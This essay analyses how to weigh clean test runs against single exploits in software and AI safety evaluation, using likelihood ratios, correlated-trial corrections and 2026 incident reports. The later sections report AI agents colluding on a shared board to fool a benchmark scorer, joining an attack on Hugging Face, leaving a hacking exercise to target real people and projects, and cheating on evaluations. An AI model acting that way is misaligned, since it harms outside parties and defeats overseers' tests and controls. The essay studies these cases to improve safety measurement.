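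Littlewood and Strigini also looked at programs that do fail and get repaired. After 40 failures in tests of one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new estimate. Testing first reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later repair improves the program less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the program has to run for a long time again before anyone can be confident in the repair. That is a problem for a project like curl, whose developers make about ten changes a day.

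The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which is reasonable for a program doing the same job year after year but much less so for one under attack. The formula would have given OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw an even chance of lasting another 27 years, but it doesn't account for the arrival of a better searcher.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject about 20 years later and stood by their basic message. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but that shifted the doubt to whether the testing software worked and could recognize a failure. The lean-zip fuzzers mainly detected crashes and memory errors, so they could miss other kinds of failure.

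They also wanted to emphasize a distinction that helps explain why proofs and tests work well together. A proof is evidence that a program has no faults of a certain kind, not that its failure rate is below some small number. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program is faultless and a 50% chance that it fails about once in 1,000 hours. After 5,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it is faultless is over 99%, and a faultless program can run for any length of time without failing. But the test works this well only because the flawed version would fail fairly often. If it would fail once in a million hours, the same 5,000 hours would raise the chance that the program is faultless from 50% to just 50.1%.

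### One failure against a clean result

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) worked out when one failure in tests of AI models should count for more than any number of successes. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a computer security employer that may have a commercial interest in how people value such tests, but the mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful answers. Under the risky one, the rate is p, and under the acceptable one it is rp, where r is less than 1. If r is one half, the rates differ twofold. For n independent prompts, the likelihood ratio in favour of the risky hypothesis is

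- ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1−r)) if no answer is harmful, and
- about (1/r) × e^(−np(1−r)) if exactly one is.

The extra factor of 1/r appears because the risky model is 1/r times as likely to produce that one harmful answer. The two results move the odds by the same factor, in opposite directions, when

np(1 − r) = ln(1/r) − np(1 − r),

which gives p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)). With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, and r = 1/2, this crossing rate is 0.133%.

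At the crossing rate, neither result provides much evidence. A clean result divides the odds of the risky hypothesis by the square root of 2, which lowers a 50% probability to 41%, and a single failure raises it from 50% to 59%. The table shows the factor by which each result multiplies these odds at other rates, again with 520 prompts.

| Risky rate | Acceptable rate | No harmful answers | Exactly one |
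|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.133% | 0.067% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Kaur correctly concludes that above the crossing rate, a clean result outweighs a single failure. But in the top two rows, a single failure is also evidence of safety, because a risky model should have failed more often. At a rate of 1%, it would have failed about five times. The two results support opposite conclusions only when the risky rate is below about 0.27%, so a clean result outweighs an opposing single failure only between 0.133% and 0.27%.

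The bottom row is closer to the situation with rare exploits, and it clearly illustrates conservation of expected evidence. Both kinds of model would pass the test about 95% of the time or more, so a pass changes the odds almost not at all. A failure is unlikely but nearly doubles the odds, and it can't more than double them because the hypotheses differ only twofold.

One confirmed exploit settles whether any exploit exists, unless the confirmation was mistaken. If mistakes happen 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 100 in favor of an exploit existing. For a very rare exploit, no feasible number of clean prompts would give equally strong evidence that none exists. Clean runs do count against the claim that training finds exploits reliably, because that claim depends on how often training finds them.

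Kaur's formula can also give the number of clean prompts needed to divide the odds of the risky hypothesis by ten. If the rival hypothesis has a rate half as high, this takes 458 prompts at a risky rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should want the odds divided by 100, which takes twice as many prompts as dividing them by ten.

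A skilled attacker can provide the same evidence much faster. If a red team would break a risky system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is risky by nine. Matching that would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a risky rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also break the acceptable system 85% of the time, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. A failed campaign can therefore be weak evidence even when the team usually breaks risky systems.

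Estimating the 90% requires testing the red team on a system known to have the weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur says that developers often build such systems but almost never report the results. DARPA's original drone and helicopter served as rough positive controls, since the red team took over both. But both were easy targets, so the team's success is little evidence of how likely it was to find one subtle flaw in the rebuilt versions.

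### Trials that are not independent

All of these formulas count independent trials, and most searches include fewer of these than the reported total. Test prompts are often written in groups from the same template. A model that refuses one prompt in a group will probably refuse the rest, so the later prompts add little evidence.

Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, the failure rate could then be as high as 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur cautions that this correction is an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly when it is large.

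The unit of counting can also be unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, which describes a test with 328 prompts. Four of them led to an answer that the graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting these as four failures in 328 trials gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the report does not give the number of harmful answers among the resulting 1,640, so we can't calculate the rate per answer, which matters most to users.

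When a red team learns from each attempt, the whole campaign counts as one independent trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one in response to the last, has completed one trial, and a second would need a different person starting from scratch. By this standard, HACMS provides a handful of trials. A training algorithm that generates 76,800 answers in each of three runs provides three, if the question is how often a run ends in exploitation.

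### Attackers do not sample at random

Even perfectly independent trials show only how often a system fails on inputs like those tested. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction about software requires a test that is statistically representative of real use. They add that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

Kaur checked how well two common sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, represent what people send to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. The queries were a sample of ordinary use, so this does not show that the tests are unlike real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But without an argument linking the test to deployment, a test that finds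 no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in deployment. All the failures might come from kinds of prompts that the test almost never includes and that users or attackers send constantly.

Fuzzing shows how large the gap can be. Fuzzers ran the faulty FFmpeg code five million times without triggering its flaw, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 1.7 million. That limit may well have been correct for the fuzzers' own inputs, but Mythos still found the flaw. lean-zip's verified code ran 105,823,818 times without a memory error, which gives a limit of about one in 35 million, but this too applies only to the inputs the fuzzers generated.

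The bug in Lean's runtime shows how random testing can miss a flaw that an attacker would find quickly. It occurs when a program asks for an array whose size is one of the 24 largest numbers that fit in 64 bits. A fuzzer that chose sizes completely at random would hit one of them about once in 8 × 10¹⁷ attempts, or roughly once every 24 years at a billion attempts per second. An attacker who knows that computer arithmetic wraps around would try the largest number first, and well-designed fuzzers include such extreme values for the same reason.

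## Weighing unexploited loopholes against vivid exploits

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. How far the attack supports the wider claim that strong optimizers find and use exploits depends on how many agents could have joined it and what the others did. A training run that missed an exploit is also relevant to that claim, though it can look like weak evidence next to such an attack.

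### How many agents could have joined?

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to be isolated from the rest. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 had exchanged messages on a shared board, mostly about ways to fool the benchmark's scorer. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

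| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, so the 4% assumes at least 20,000. The 4% is relevant to someone who wants to know how often launching an agent on this benchmark led to the attack, while the 90% is more relevant to someone who plans to let agents talk to each other. All the counts are approximate, because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents involved were copies of Sol.

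Agents that did not join had not necessarily declined. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out completely. Several others had doubts but carried on, and the investigators found none that alerted a person. Most of the tens of thousands of agents apparently never used the board. The investigators only had transcripts from agents that came into contact with it or showed signs of the intrusion, so it is unknown what the rest would have done.

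The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly across the tasks, at least 6,000 had an impossible one, about five times as many as used the board. So most agents with a strong reason to cheat never used the board, though they may have cheated in other ways.

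The attack also involved an exploit that many agents left unused. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the answer alone would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. The investigators did not check what each agent finally submitted, so some may have used the cheat after all. This counts as unwillingness under the earlier definitions, but it was not restraint, since the agents held back only because they thought the cheat would fail.

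### An incident with fuller counts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a simulated hacking exercise. In 10 runs, agents left the exercise and targeted real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

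AISI gives enough detail to work out a rate for each of the two main models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall rate of 8% therefore describes none of the models well. Even zero in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, if the runs were independent and the five models behaved alike.

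The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do with that access. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

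No agent in the 122 runs tried to break out of the sandbox. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about 2.5% under these conditions. This is weak evidence that the models would respect a stricter sandbox, because these agents already had internet access and had less reason to escape.

### Agents that copy each other

Neither incident consisted of independent trials. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the Hugging Face attack before one confirmed that another agent's way in worked, and participation then rose above 90%. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. In AISI's tests, most of the unsanctioned actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier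 agent had left behind.

Finding an exploit and using one that somebody else has found are therefore separate events with very different rates. Suppose each agent has only a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way in. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%.

If agents share what they find and nearly all of them use it, hundreds may attack even though 999 out of 1,000 would have found nothing alone. By sharing, a group can fairly reliably find an exploit that a single agent would find only eventually.

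The message boards are better evidence of reliable discovery than the 700 attackers because the discoveries, though few, were much closer to independent. Agents set up a board in June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July. Within about a day of the new runs starting, agents had created two more, and the agent behind the main one did not know about the other.

### A clean test that did not carry over

OpenAI later built a test of whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when its task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

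Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in independent testers' evaluations, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain public software projects. Examples like these show that Astra can still misbehave, but not how often it does, so they can't be compared with Sol's 48.2%.

OpenAI may have trained Astra out of the behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack without changing how it behaves in other situations. That is a guess, but the zero in OpenAI's test clearly did not mean Astra would behave well elsewhere.

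### Why exploits get reported

An investigation usually begins because something has gone wrong. AISI started its review after an alert about unusual data transfers, and a run that ends as expected gives nobody a reason to write a report. A report of an exploit is therefore weak evidence of how common the exploit is. If a model exploits a flaw in 1% of runs, the probability of at least one exploit in 1,000 independent runs is 99.996%, and if the rate is 20%, the probability is practically 100%. The headline would be the same, but there would be about 10 exploits in the first case and about 200 in the second.

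The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. That would make the list of incidents more complete. To calculate an incident rate, companies would also have to record how many runs offered the same opportunity but ended without an incident.

Selective reporting can also make a model look safer. Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's 0% but left out the independent findings, which appear in the system card. Socket sells software security, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the omission is easy to check.

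Pre-registration helps with both problems. Researchers publish the task, the number of runs and the definition of an exploit before they start, and then report every run. For agents, the report should also give the number of runs in which the agent noticed the exploit, since an agent can decline to use only an exploit it has noticed.

### What the counts mean for each claim

A confirmed exploit proves only that the system containing it can be exploited. For example, the flaws in Hugging Face's servers are no evidence of a flaw in the parts of seL4 that its proofs cover.

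Full counts matter most for the claim that training reliably finds exploits. In Countdown-Code, two of eight models learned to cheat without help. If each had a 90% chance of finding the exploit, the probability of seeing at most two cheaters would be

0.1⁸ + 8 × 0.9 × 0.1⁷ + 28 × 0.9² × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.00002.

Six of the eight were Qwen models, so their results may be related. But even if the eight amount to only four independent trials with one cheater, a 90% success rate would produce that result only 0.4% of the time. This is strong evidence against a 90% rate for that kind of training on that task, but it doesn't count against a rate of 50%, which would produce two or fewer cheaters among eight models about 14% of the time.

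The same result is also consistent with the claim that a strong enough search eventually finds the exploit. If each further run had a 25% chance of finding it, ten more runs would have a 94% chance of finding it at least once.

Data on agents show the same contrast. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its hacking evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. At those rates, a 95% chance of catching at least one attempt would take 23 independent runs for Sol and 37 for Mythos Preview. Readers told only that every model cheats, or only that most runs contain no cheating, will probably get the wrong idea, although both statements are accurate.

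### Why exploits might deserve more weight

A defender has to block every route because an attacker needs only one that works. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. That block rate offers little reassurance when a single breach is enough to steal a secret or release a dangerous model.

Attackers also choose where to search, so an average over many models and tasks includes combinations that no attacker would pick. Someone who wanted an agent to misbehave in AISI's exercise would use Mythos 5, give it an impossible task and start again whenever it behaved, rather than choose a model at random and get the average rate of 8%.

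Searchers improve too, as the Firefox results showed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more recent comparison of Astra and Sol, on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better on easy, medium and hard challenges, and it found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, so Sol's failures on those targets reflected its own limits more than the targets' security. Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category.

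A working exploit, unlike a failed search, stays useful until someone fixes the flaw. It can also spread, as the message board showed, so it has to be found only once.

### Why failed searches might deserve more weight

The harm from routine failures depends on how often they happen. If a company runs an agent a million times a day, a misbehaviour rate of 10% means 100,000 incidents and a rate of 0.01% means 100. One striking transcript could occur at either rate. A company that judged its models by their worst transcript could easily replace a model that rarely misbehaves with one that misbehaves constantly but less dramatically.

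Repairs also accumulate, as they have in curl. AISI began adding stricter network controls and live monitoring to its exercises after its own incident. Once developers fix a flaw, the exploit is evidence about an older version of the system, and later searches that find nothing are better evidence about the current one. Anyone who still gives repaired exploits full weight will underestimate how much safer the system has become.

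This argument is weaker when a repair blocks only one of many similar routes, as in Arbital's example of an AI that switches to cocaine after heroin is blocked. Astra's mixed record in tests may be another example. Clean runs are good evidence of a successful repair only if the new search also covered the similar routes.

Many attempts also fail at a later barrier, so counting every attempt as a breach would overstate the danger. All of the most serious attempts in AISI's incident failed, and the investigation found no resulting harm, though AISI warns that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

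### Probability and cost

Much of the disagreement over how to weigh these cases comes from confusing the likelihood of a failure with its severity. Estimates of likelihood depend on all the evidence, including the uneventful runs. Severity depends on what the system can reach and whether anyone can undo the damage. A frightening exploit may be a good reason to revise an estimate of severity, but it does not make the failure more frequent. A failure that follows a long clean record can still do just as much damage.

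Suppose one kind of exploit costs $100 to put right and another costs $10 million, and a company will accept an expected loss of at most $10 per run. It can tolerate the cheap exploit in up to one run in ten, but the expensive one in only one run in a million. By the rule of three, the number of clean runs needed to support each limit is

n ≈ 3 × cost of a failure / acceptable loss per run.

That gives 30 runs for the cheap exploit and 3 million for the expensive one. A clean record of 1,000 runs is more than enough for the first, but for the second it still allows an expected loss of up to $30,000 per run. Two people could agree completely about what the 1,000 runs show and reasonably make opposite decisions.

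Averages work well for losses that a company can absorb and learn from, but not for irreversible ones, because the first failure may leave no chance to make repairs. It then makes sense to demand much stronger evidence of safety, or to rely on a barrier that limits the damage however the agent behaves. The malicious code in AISI's incident did little harm because a person reviewed it before accepting it. In a project that accepted changes automatically, an agent with the same rate of misbehaviour could have done far more damage.
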